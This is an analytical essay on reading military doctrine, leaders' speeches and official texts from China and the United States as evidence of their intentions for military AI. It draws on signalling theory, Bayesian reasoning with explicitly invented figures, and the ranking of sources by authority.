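# Military doctrine and leaders' statements as evidence of what states intend to do with AI

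## Why intent matters for military AI and what counts as a statement of it

Military artificial intelligence is the use of AI by armed forces, from software that schedules aircraft repairs to drones that select targets. China and the United States, the leading powers in the field, publish a great deal about it. Chinese officers write essays and textbooks on "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), the Chinese military's term for war shaped by AI, autonomy and data. American defence secretaries issue AI strategies, and leaders in both countries give speeches on the subject. Foreign governments and researchers study these writings and speeches for clues to what each state intends to do.

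States' words help show what they intend to do with AI because the equipment itself is hard to interpret. Someone who can see a battleship or a missile silo knows most of what it is for, but AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, and the equipment for both is largely the same.

### What a data centre leaves open

Suppose a state fills a building with 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit for counting AI hardware, and trains a general-purpose model there, like the one behind ChatGPT. Finding the building is easier than finding out what the state intends to do with the model. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the one satellite-image study they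 rely on, a classifier detected every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. Electricity records help less, because cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories also draw a flat load day and night.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call it "a large leap" from locating a data centre to determining its use. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, a paper written at OpenAI, splits that leap into smaller questions, which are whether the hardware is working on large general models at all, whether it is training a new model or running a finished one, and whether the work is civilian or military. Heat, water and power consumption help somewhat in identifying training, but hardly at all in telling civilian from military work, since both use the same chips, algorithms and most of the same training data.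 A model that helps doctors with diagnosis can be adapted to help medics sort the wounded on a battlefield, and one that answers customers can be adapted for intelligence analysis. This takes fine-tuning, a short second round of training on specialised data, which costs far less than the original training and leaves much less for a satellite to detect.

Hickey finds it easier to tell what a model is for once it is inside a weapon, because launchers and missiles have visible shapes and known ranges. Hickey also expected armed forces to prefer older, sturdier chips to the newest ones, which would have given observers another clue. That may still hold for equipment in the field, but American practice has gone the other way for planning and office work. In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a memorandum from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department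 of Defense since 2025), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to get the latest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of public release. By September 2026, versions of ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on a Pentagon platform for three million staff, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to...* Civilians and soldiers now use the same families of models, which photographs of the data centres would not have revealed.

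It is even harder to tell from outside whether the work breaks an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed AI treaties with hard ceilings on the number of operations in a training run, one at 10<sup>24</sup>, one at 10<sup>25</sup> and two at 10<sup>27</sup>. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would violate the first two and require a licence under the other two. If each chip sustains about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the imagined cluster reaches 10<sup>25</sup> in roughly a month and 10<sup>26</sup> in nine or ten months, with no visible change to the building.

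A rule could also address purpose directly. Baker and colleagues consider a limit on frontier models specialised for military use. Inspectors might check compliance by looking for weapons data in the training material, but small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications, they add. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a state could put nominally civilian computing to restricted military uses, and that some high-risk military applications may not depend on any easily detected facility.

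People with inside access could learn much more. Baker and colleagues describe six approaches, including security features in the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and protection for whistleblowers. They think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with these approaches, but the technical ones still need substantial research. For now, outsiders have to infer purpose from other evidence, and public statements are the most plentiful kind.

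### Wishes, orders, readiness and secrets

A text on military AI can contain evidence of what a leadership wants, what it has ordered and funded, what its forces are ready to use, and what it would hide. These four often differ, and much of the confusion about military AI comes from treating evidence of one as evidence of another.

"Programmatic intent" means that a state's leadership has ordered a particular programme and given it people, money and a goal. A sincere wish or a general interest in the technology does not qualify.

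Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 is useful because it contains all four. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force and "Military AI Dominance". His orders are much more specific. He set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader who must show progress every month, and gave every military department and command 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow them. He named sources of money, including the large budget act of 2025 and a reserve withheld from other budgets, but gave no sums. On readiness, he set only a deadline for users to demonstrate the first results within six months, so in January there was nothing yet to count as a working force. He also referred to "special initiatives" in classified annexes but did not describe them.

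Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, on 30 July 2026 are much less informative. According to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), Xi called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". The report gives 2027 as the target year for the centenary goals of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the party's armed forces, but gives no programme, budget or date for the intelligent system. It is good evidence of what the leadership wants but poor evidence of whether a funded programme exists, because a news agency's summary of a speech would be unlikely to include the budget.

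Complaints by military writers sometimes contain evidence about readiness. Zhang Xicheng (2026), in *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (roughly, "Striving to be first on the intelligentized track"), admits that some units have received new equipment but still plan and command by old habits, and warns that advanced devices remain scattered technological ornaments without shared data and trained people. An author urging reform has a motive to emphasize current problems, so the complaint doesn't establish how common this one is. Still, it is a reminder that a unit may have new equipment and not be able to fight with it.

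Secrets are the hardest of the four to learn about from what states publish. Hickey notes that developers often test civilian models openly while armed forces test theirs covertly. A state that says nothing about a project may therefore have none or may be hiding one.

### Capability, doctrine and declaratory policy

Capability is what a state could do with the equipment, people and knowledge it has, whatever it plans. The imagined cluster is a capability, and so is a trained model that nobody has yet adapted for an army. Capability limits what a state can realistically intend, but it does not show what the state has decided. Military scholars quoted in Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* make this point about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy's central question was how far the Soviet Union would go and he could not answer it by counting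 missiles.

Doctrine is officially sanctioned teaching on how armed forces are to fight, so an officer's essay is not doctrine, even in an official newspaper. A Chinese *gangyao* (纲要) is an outline or set of guidelines that Breaking Defense (2021) compares to a field manual with the authority of doctrine. In November 2020 the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, issued a *gangyao* on joint operations, which combine several services. *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine* (Finkelstein, 2021) describes it as the first update of joint doctrine in 20 years. It was labelled "trial", but the commission ordered all levels of the armed forces to study and implement it, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military releases outline to improve joint combat capabilities*. A defence ministry spokesman called it the "top-level code of conduct" in the doctrine system, as reported in PLA Daily's *China's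 guidelines on joint operations aim for future warfare* (2020). Such doctrine does not by itself establish that anyone has paid for a particular AI system.

Declaratory policy is what a government publicly says it will or will not do with a weapon or technology. A well-known example is the requirement in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, that operators continue to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The requirement is an instruction to the department's staff and, because the directive is public, also a message to everyone else.

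### The kinds of text

Six kinds of text make up most of the evidence, including speeches, strategies and doctrine. Hegseth gave a speech on 12 January 2026, three days after issuing the AI strategy and two companion memoranda. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, treats the speech and memoranda as one package. The best-known Chinese strategy on AI is the State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017, a mainly civilian plan with passages on defence. An American example of doctrine is the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025).

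Textbooks are a more useful source on China than on the United States. The PLA's National Defence University revises its *Science of Military Strategy*, a teaching text for officers, every few years, and foreign analysts study each edition. The *U.S. Army War College Guide to National Security Issues*, a collection of teaching essays, is a rough equivalent, but it predates the current wave of AI.

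Newspaper essays have no exact American match either. Essays on AI, including Zhang's, appear regularly in PLA Daily, the Chinese armed forces' own newspaper. A month before Zhang's, it published *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026) ("Grasping the timing and momentum of military intelligentization"), which begins with a quotation from Friedrich Engels on how technical advances change the way armies fight, often against their commanders' will. The closest American counterpart is commentary from military universities, such as *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS at the National Defense University in Washington. The paper marks its reading of Hegseth's strategy as opinion with the words "We opine".

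| Kind of text | Chinese example | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Xi Jinping to the Politburo, July 2026 | Pete Hegseth, January 2026 |
| Strategy | New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, 2017 | AI strategy of the Department of War, January 2026 |
| Directive | Central Military Commission's order to implement the joint operations guidelines, 2020 | Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons |
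| Doctrinal manual | Guidelines on Joint Operations (Trial), 2020 | U.S. Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1, 2025 |
| Military textbook | *Science of Military Strategy*, 2020 edition | *U.S. Army War College Guide to National Security Issues* |
| Newspaper essay | Zhang in PLA Daily, November 2026 | Nearest match: the INSS essay |

The categories overlap. Hegseth's strategy contains many directives, and the Chinese guidelines of 2020 came with an order to carry them out. A title is therefore a weak guide to how binding a text is, which depends more on its author, publisher and approval process.

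### Two ways to misread them

One error is to treat talk about the future as a programme. In 1969 General William Westmoreland, a senior American commander, described a future battlefield run on data, with almost instant targeting and firing and little need for people to intervene. The Just Security essay cites this as a warning that such a future may always seem close without arriving. A foreign analyst who had read Westmoreland's vision as a plan for the next few years would have been wrong by decades. The essay also notes that people tend to see intention where there is none, which makes this error easy to make.

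In military AI, misjudging a rival's intent can also reinforce itself. Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". Zhang tells Chinese readers that they must compete with the opponent for time and opportunity. Both were urging on their own side, but the other government could take either text as proof that its rival is already racing. Hickey similarly fears that states that cannot tell civilian from military AI may misjudge one another and escalate without meaning to.

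The opposite error is to dismiss a programme that a government has announced. Hegseth's memorandum invites it, with project names like "Swarm Forge" and "Ender's Foundry" and a good deal of chest-beating. But one of the seven projects was GenAI.mil, the platform meant to put leading commercial models in the hands of all three million staff, and that is the platform to which the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok by September. A reader who had written off the whole document as slogans would have missed it. (Its progress is no evidence about the other six.)

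An analyst who demands budgets and contracts before believing a statement will seldom be misled by an essay, but will learn of some real programmes late. Believing every announcement makes surprises rare, but it may help to start an arms race or persuade a government to reject limits it could have accepted. How much proof to ask for depends on which mistake would do more harm. It also depends on how much more likely a state with a programme is to publish the text than a state without one, and on whether the speaker would have lost anything by making a false statement.

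## How much a statement can prove

The likelihood ratio quantifies the comparison between states with a programme and states without one. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Even alarming evidence does not help decide whether the hypothesis is true if its ratio is 1.

The rule for using the ratio is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

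posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the analyst's odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an article from the CIA's journal, explains that intelligence agencies took an interest in probability theory because their analysts usually work from incomplete evidence and already use phrases like "very likely".

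### A worked example

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a state has a secret programme to build weapons that choose their own targets. The table shows how much each piece of evidence, taken alone, would change those odds. All the figures are invented.

| Evidence | Probability with a programme | Probability without | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
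| A general says "AI will decide future wars" | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | about 11% |
| An order for the programme leaks, with funding attached | 30% | 3% | 10 | about 53% |
| The government denies having a programme | 95% | 99% | 0.96 | about 9.6% |
| Ten articles repeat the general's line, and the analyst counts them as independent | – | – | 1.125<sup>10</sup>, or about 3.2 | about 27% (wrongly) |

The general's remark barely changes the estimate because generals nearly everywhere say something like it. The leaked order changes it a great deal because states without a programme very rarely produce one. An analyst will usually not see such an order, though, because in this example 70% of states with a programme never let one out.

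A denial is almost worthless, since nearly every government would issue it. The lack of a denial could be worth much more. On the same figures, 5% of states with a programme would fail to deny it when asked, against 1% of states without. That is a ratio of 5, enough to raise the estimate to about 36%. (Governments that refuse to comment on any secret programme, real or not, spoil this test.)

The ten articles are easy to overcount if they come from a state-run press. Multiplying once for each article would be right if the ten writers had reached the same view separately. If one editorial office told them all what to write, the last nine articles add almost nothing, and the right answer stays near 11%.

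The starting estimate matters as much as the evidence. Even if two analysts agreed about the leaked order, one who began at 50% would reach 91%, while one who began at 1% would reach only 9%. No one knows the true percentages. The CIA's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, which describes analysts' trials of the method on real problems, acknowledges "many limitations" and less satisfying results on the Middle East than in the other two studies. The rule is most useful for checking an argument, because using it requires the analyst to ask how often an innocent state would have produced the same words.

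### Cheap talk

States will often make statements that don't reflect their intentions if doing so has no downside. A statement is called cheap talk when the downside for the speaker is the same whether it is true or false, and most public remarks on military AI come close to that.

A statement can be informative even when the speaker faces no direct penalty for making a false one, which economists call cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and a receiver who must act on the sender's message. In the model, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies. In the most informative equilibrium, the receiver learns more from the message when the two sides' preferences are closer.

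A simple version from Wolitzky's (2024) *Lecture 4* for MIT students shows why. The readiness of a state's military AI lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The government knows the value and, hoping to deter attack, wants foreigners to act as if it were 0.1 higher. If foreigners believed exact figures, the government would add 0.1 to each one. Foreigners would learn to subtract it, and exact reporting would break down.

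Vaguer words can still convey information. If the government calls its forces "early" below 0.3 and "advanced" above it, foreigners respond to the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A government at exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by choosing one word over the other. Governments below 0.3 do better with "early" and those above it with "advanced". But if the government wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, its words carry no information. The same happens whenever its interests and those of foreigners are directly opposed. Even when their interests are closer, it is always possible that foreigners ignore every statement and that the government, expecting this, says anything.

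Rivals rarely have wholly opposed interests, since both usually want to avoid a war that neither intended. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager discusses noncommittal German statements that could hardly have staked Germany's reputation with Russia. He argues that such statements can still be informative because a threat risks a breach in relations, which gives a government reason not to make one lightly. Statements can also reveal priorities. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) recalls that the United States acknowledged in the 1960s that it would back down over Czechoslovakia. This gave up a chance of getting its way on both Czechoslovakia and Berlin, but it made the American commitment to Berlin more believable.

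### Signals, indices and costs

*The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, distinguishes signals, which an actor can send with little effort, from indices, which observers think the actor cannot easily manipulate. Snyder's 2000 profile, *Robert Jervis*, describes indices as too hard to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. A speech about drone swarms is a signal. The number of drone operators that an army trains and promotes, year after year, is closer to an index, because an army that was bluffing would have to reshape its own ranks to keep up the bluff. An index can lose its value as evidence, though, if the army learns what foreign analysts are counting.

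Snyder treats Jervis's distinction between signals and indices as an earlier version of the one between "cheap talk" and "costly signals". The two distinctions match only loosely, because a government sends a costly signal on purpose but may reveal an index without noticing.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can tie their hands, for example by making a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by spending money at once, as when they mobilise troops. Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind of signal. Slantchev points out that military moves do both, because troops at the border are expensive and also change what a leader will want to do next.

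Yoder's rule is that a credible signal must leave a dishonest sender worse off, though not necessarily an honest one. A leader who means to keep a promise loses nothing by making it publicly. A huge parade may be very expensive and still prove little, if governments with and without a working weapon would be equally willing to pay for it.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two more kinds of costly signal. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a base abroad, fall due later whatever the state does. A state pays reducible costs at once but can recover some of them through what it does later. Quek's example is bomb shelters, which are expensive but reduce a state's losses if it goes to war. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found examples of all four kinds in AI.

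| Mechanism | When the state pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | CSET's AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testbeds and other test facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, often year after year | No | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
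| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, it can recover part | Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect |

CSET defines a costly signal as one that penalizes the sender for backing down. This definition fits tied-hands signals well, but a state bears sunk and installment costs even if it keeps its word. A testbed, for example, is expensive, but an army wants one whether it plans to use AI cautiously or recklessly, so buying one proves only that it takes AI seriously.

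Spending on test ranges may be enough evidence for an analyst who wants to know whether a state intends to pursue a military AI programme. A state that plans to field military AI gets some use out of the ranges, while a bluffing state wastes the money. The same spending can still be poor evidence that the state's aims are peaceful.

In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms made a signal more believable when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. That is encouraging for measures like interpretability, but it doesn't show that a rival government would read them correctly. CSET itself warns that officials may misread signals if they lack the context to judge a technology, and that American talk of "democratic AI" could put off partners who don't share those values and invite charges of hypocrisy. Real observers may not follow the theory either, as Yarhi-Milo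 argues that political leaders and intelligence agencies pay attention to different indicators.

### Can promises about powerful AI be believed?

A promise is hardest to make credible when the speaker expects to become too strong to punish. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could convince rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. By AI they mean systems that outperform people at most or all mental work. They accept that such an advantage may prove impossible and that rivals may fear it anyway, perhaps enough to attack first. The American and Chinese statements of 2026 on human control of military AI are narrower promises, but they raise the same question of what would happen to a government that broke them.

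Patell and Guest see two main obstacles. One is the shift in power. Good behaviour by a state that others can still punish is weak evidence of how it will behave once they can't, and a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. The other obstacle is that intentions change. A new president may not share the last one's aims, and the same president may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

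In the model, a state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. The state sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack before the state gains its advantage. Sunk costs don't distinguish the two types, because the aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding an early war. It will accept any sunk cost the restrained state accepts, wait until it has the advantage, and then strike.

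Tied hands can work in the model only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the aggressive state's gain from breaking it. In that case both kinds of state make the promise and keep it. A promise may therefore give a rival good evidence of what a state will do without showing what the state wants.

Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties would be large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the country benefited, and foreign governments might have little leverage left. They find reducible costs more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But the potential loss would have to be large enough to matter, and an all-powerful United States might be able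 to seize the chips back. They also consider building AI systems that refuse to help with such an attack. A rival would need to be sure that the known systems refuse and that no hidden ones exist, and outsiders cannot yet verify either with much confidence.

The prospects improve if the rival is unsure about the technology as well as about American aims. In the model, attacking early means a war, while waiting risks a much worse loss. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the loss is four times as bad as the war. Attacking then makes sense only if the rival thinks it has more than a 25% chance of suffering the loss. If it sees a 50% chance that AI can confer such power, a 50% chance that America would get it first, and a 60% chance that America would use it, the chance of the loss is 15% and the rival waits. If it is certain of the first two, the chance is 60%. A modest promise could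 dissuade a rival near the 25% threshold from attacking, but would do little to dissuade one at 60%.

Whether promises about AI can reassure a rival seems to depend on how certain that rival already is. Patell and Guest show convincingly that words and money would not reassure a rival who was sure of American dominance and suspected the worst. Few governments are likely to be so sure. If officials repeat private diplomatic assurances consistently over years, even these, which Patell and Guest class as cheap talk, may shift a less certain government's beliefs a little.

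### Admissions, denials and bluffs

An admission against interest is a statement that harms the speaker if people believe it. It is usually stronger evidence than a denial. Guilty and innocent governments both issue denials, but an innocent government has little reason to admit to a forbidden weapon, because an admission risks sanctions, countermeasures and the loss of allies. In terms of the worked example, an admission is rare among states with a programme and much rarer among states without one.

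Game theory supports the same instinct. Wolitzky notes that if everyone knows a speaker wants to look strong, it seems natural that the speaker can credibly "confess" to being at the bottom of the scale. An army eager to impress foreigners is more believable when it says its units cannot use their new equipment than when it boasts about those units.

How much an admission proves depends largely on whose interest it harms. Zhang's complaint in PLA Daily embarrassed the army but served Zhang, who wanted reform, so it was only partly an admission against interest.

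An admission may also be a bluff. A weak state may want enemies to believe in a weapon it doesn't have, and a peaceful one may pose as aggressive to deter attack. The risk is greatest when nobody can check the claim. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) modelled cyber deterrence with a defender who could convey its power to retaliate only through statements that attackers couldn't check. They found no equilibrium in which the defender always revealed its true strength. If attackers believed every claim of strength, weak defenders would make the claim too.

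Claims about military AI are hard to prove. A government can test a missile in front of foreign sensors, but demonstrating a targeting model shows little about how it would perform in war, and publishing the full details would help an enemy defeat it. A boast about secret AI is therefore less credible than a boast about missiles, even when it sounds like an admission.

Deception can also weaken the leaked order as evidence. Suppose the state is known to plant false documents, so that the chance of seeing such an order without a programme is 15% instead of 3%. The ratio then falls from 10 to 2, and the order raises the estimate from 10% to only about 18%. An internal order that the state never expected foreigners to read is much better evidence than one that reached a foreign newspaper at a time that suited the state.

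### Whether intentions can be known at all

Some scholars think that trying to work out states' intentions is largely wasted effort. John Mearsheimer, a prominent realist, holds that states can never be certain of one another's intentions. Sebastian Rosato makes the fullest case for this view, and the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015) gives a short version. Rosato defines intentions as plans about the threat or use of force over the medium to long term, and argues that only a handful of people know them, even in a democracy, and that those people can lie. Behaviour is also a poor guide, on this account, because states rarely disarm enough to prove anything, need weapons for many purposes, and often cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, as delegates found at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932. Even a correct reading may not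 stay correct, since leaders and circumstances change.

In a later book, Rosato reexamines periods of supposed trust between great powers, including the end of the Cold War, and finds that the governments still mistrusted each other.

Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to Rosato's article in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal. Glaser and Kydd belong to a school of thought in which costly signals can reveal a state's aims. For example, a state can cut its forces, pass up an easy conquest, accept arms control, or buy defensive weapons when offensive ones would be more efficient. These steps would hinder a state bent on expansion, so they should shift a rival's beliefs.

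Rosato makes a strong case that states cannot be certain of each other's intentions, but a much weaker one that they cannot estimate them. Suppose a peaceful state is 60% likely to accept intrusive inspections and a hostile one 20%. If a rival initially thinks the state is 50% likely to be peaceful, acceptance would raise that estimate to 75%. That leaves plenty of room for mistrust, but it might still justify a smaller arms budget. The governments that mistrusted each other in Rosato's historical cases may therefore still have learned something about each other's intentions.

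The optimists have a different problem, because hostile states may send the same signals as peaceful ones. Yoder explains that this is likely when a state is rising, since a rising power with hostile aims does well to cooperate while it is weak, avoid opposition, and press its demands later. American observers could therefore learn little about China's intentions from its cooperative behaviour in the early 2000s, because a hostile China would also have had good reason to cooperate. Restraint may also be dangerous for a peaceful state with other enemies, so the absence of a peaceful signal doesn't prove hostility. Yoder concludes that reassurance is harder than showing resolve, but possible.

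Military AI makes the optimists' position even harder to maintain. Their signals work best when observers can tell defensive equipment from offensive, but with the chips and models described earlier, observers cannot even tell civilian work from military.

But Rosato and the others are mainly arguing about whether a state will use force in the years ahead. It is easier to establish whether a state has already ordered and funded a particular AI programme, because the decision has been made, many people have to know of it, and the work takes money and staff. Rosato's point about changing leaders hardly applies here, although secrecy and deception are still problems. An analyst can therefore be pessimistic about knowing what China or America will want in 2040 and still be fairly confident about what either is building now.

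A state that wants to avoid opposition has reason to understate its aims, while one bargaining over a dispute has reason to exaggerate them. Yoder thinks China has moved from the first position towards the second over Taiwan and the South China Sea, as its growth slowed and its conflict with the United States became clearer. Analysts who are used to assuming that China wants more than it says may now have to allow for exaggeration in its bolder statements.

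In the signalling models, the speaker also knows the truth. A head of government usually knows whether a secret programme exists, but a colonel writing in a newspaper may not. If the colonel doesn't know, and no one who does has shaped the article, the article is equally likely to appear whether or not the programme exists, so its likelihood ratio is 1, however sincere the colonel is.

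## Establishing who is speaking and with what authority

Analysts try to establish who wrote a text, and for whom, before they interpret it, because a colonel's knowledge of secret programmes, for example, depends largely on the colonel's post. This helps them judge the text's authoritativeness, meaning how closely it binds the leadership or represents its views.

### Grading a source

The analyst first identifies the author and their post, the publisher, the approval process, the intended audience and the date. The approval process usually matters more than the author's post. Approval by the Central Military Commission commits the armed forces to what the text says, while approval by only a newspaper editor shows that the view is permissible.

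Even a very authoritative book can be hard to interpret because of its intended audience. Erickson's *The Science of Military Strategy* reviews the English version of a strategy book from the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The book's editors were two major generals who advised China's top military and political bodies, so Erickson had no doubt that it reflected some of the thinking behind policy. But the academy's experts had translated it for foreigners, and Erickson advised readers to consider what message the PLA wanted to send them.

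The analyst then asks whether the text is an order, a textbook, a proposal or an attempt to persuade. An order names people who must act and often sets a deadline. A textbook explains principles. A proposal describes what the army should do, which usually means the army isn't doing it yet. Writers who set out to persuade want something else, such as money or prestige.

One author's proposal can easily be mistaken for a state's plan. *China military watch*, a column in the Australian think tank publication The Strategist, summarises a PLA Daily article by Tang Jiaming on surprise attack. Tang argues that the PLA should develop a "technological edge" and study enemy commanders' psychology. A later writer who drops the "should" and replaces Tang's name with "the PLA" would be presenting his or her advice as a Chinese programme.

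### How the PLA makes its doctrine

Chinese military doctrine starts with the party. *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, a RAND Corporation study by Burke, Gunness and colleagues, describes three levels. The top level is the party's "military guiding theory", which begins with Marx and Mao and adds the thought of each later leader. The Central Military Commission turns this theory into "military strategic guidelines" (军事战略方针), which set out what kind of war the PLA should prepare for. The commission and the Academy of Military Science then work out operational concepts and doctrine for how the forces would fight.

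Turning new strategic guidelines into doctrine can take years. During the Gulf War of 1991, Jiang Zemin and his strategists watched American precision strikes and concluded that China was badly prepared for a similar war over Taiwan. In 1993 the PLA received new guidelines to prepare for "local wars under modern, high-tech conditions". Military leaders agreed on the basics of joint operations at conferences in 1996 and 1997, and in 1999 Jiang signed a new set of operations regulations, which Burke and colleagues call the first real Chinese joint doctrine. After the 2004 guidelines, the PLA developed a new generation of manuals but never formally issued them. New guidelines are therefore good evidence of what the leadership wants its forces to prepare for, but they don't reliably show when those forces will have rules for doing it.

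Most of the texts that bind the PLA are secret. The Central Military Commission has not published its strategic guidelines in recent years, or the 2020 joint operations guidelines, which Finkelstein calls "undoubtedly a controlled if not classified document". Finkelstein worked from 37 Chinese articles about the joint operations guidelines, but most recycled near-identical official wording, so they are not 37 independent sources. A few interviews added a little more, some with officers whom the press identified only by their office. Foreigners know the 2020 document's name, date and rank, but very little of what it requires commanders to do.

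*PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* (Tang, 2026) describes regulations that took effect on 1 March 2026 and tightened control over PLA research on military theory. Party committees take overall responsibility, and management departments track each project from the first request to the final evaluation. PLA Daily had criticized researchers for setting their own agendas and exaggerating their results. The regulations also provide channels for independent research and some protection for unusual ideas at an early stage. The PLA has not released the full text, so Tang relied on official summaries and a series of PLA Daily articles.

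If the regulations work as intended, a theoretical paper from 2027 will be more likely than one from 2024 to come from an assigned project. It is too early to tell whether they work. Tang also infers that the PLA probably has no plans for military operations in the next one to two years, since the overhaul has just begun. A rule about managing research seems like weak evidence for that, because a government that decides to fight can use its existing manuals.

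Burke and colleagues consider operational concepts the best available indication of how the PLA would fight, because it has not fought a major war in four decades. But a concept for fighting over Taiwan doesn't show that the leadership has decided to fight.

### Ranking the open Chinese texts

With the most binding documents out of reach, analysts rank the texts they can read.

| Text | Who stands behind it | What it is good evidence of |
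|---|---|---|
| Leader's report to a party congress | The party leadership | Goals and target dates for the whole force |
| Defence white paper | The State Council, China's cabinet | Declaratory policy, partly for foreign readers |
| *Science of Military Strategy* | The Academy of Military Science or the National Defense University | What the PLA's leading institutions think and teach about strategy |
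| *China Military Science* | The Academy of Military Science, which publishes the journal | Debate among officers and researchers |
| PLA Daily commentary in the paper's own name | The newspaper of the Central Military Commission | The political line of the moment |
| Individual essay | The author, with an editor's consent | One permissible view |

The order is approximate. A PLA Daily commentary may reflect the leadership's current wishes more closely than a textbook, although it usually covers military operations in much less detail. Xi's report to the 2017 party congress outranks everything else in the table, but its best-known military content is two target dates, 2035 for a fully modernised force and 2050 for a world-class one.

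Two institutions publish books called *Science of Military Strategy*, and foreign readers often confuse them. The Academy of Military Science issued editions in 1987, 2001 and 2013. The National Defense University issued its own in 1999 and 2015, with revisions in 2017 and 2020. *The Latest Indication of the PLA's Network Warfare Strategy* (Kania 2015) compares the academy's 2013 book with the university's 2015 book and attributes each to the right institution, but its subtitle calls them "editions" of a single work. A reader who compares the academy's 2013 book with the university's 2020 one may conclude that the PLA has changed its views, when some of the differences may only reflect different authors.

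Wuthnow (2021), in *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* (China Brief), avoided this problem by comparing the university's 2017 and 2020 versions, which the same team coordinated. The new version was only ten pages longer, with one new chapter, on logistics, and more references to intelligentization throughout. Wuthnow concluded that it was "not a fundamental rethinking" of strategy and classed such books as doctrinal teaching materials rather than doctrine. They are still worth reading closely because their authors had probably seen secret documents, including the strategic guidelines.

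Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, instead reads the same 2020 book as a "decisive doctrinal turn" and a blueprint for China's military future. Wuthnow's reading is more convincing, because the book changed less from the previous version than Mayer's reading implies. The new passage on the character of war still describes "informationized local wars", in which intelligentized features are becoming more apparent.

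Chinese leaders use the rank of the speaker to show how serious they are. Godwin and Miller, in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, find that Beijing tries to deter opponents in a crisis with a calibrated hierarchy of official protests, authoritative press comment and leadership statements. It did so before using force in Korea in 1950, against India in 1962 and against Vietnam in 1979. In a crisis, a shift from press commentary to leaders' statements is therefore a warning, even if the wording barely changes.

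Low-ranking texts can still be informative in bulk. In early 2026 Chinese authorities announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, two members of the Central Military Commission. China Brief reviewed the preceding months of PLA Daily and argued that the newspaper's daily readers were probably less surprised than others. Signs of a purge are easier to find once it has happened, so a prediction published beforehand would be a fairer test.

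### What binds the Pentagon

The United States publishes many of its binding texts online, so Chinese analysts mainly have trouble telling which ones matter, while American analysts have to guess what China's contain.

| Text | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The president and the whole department | Congress, by passing another law, or the courts |
| Directive | The whole department | The department's leadership |
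| Signed strategy memo | The officials it addresses | The secretary who signed it, or the next one |
| Joint publication | Commanders, except in exceptional circumstances | The Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Budget request | Nobody, until Congress acts | Congress, by refusing the money |
| Speech | Nobody | The speaker |

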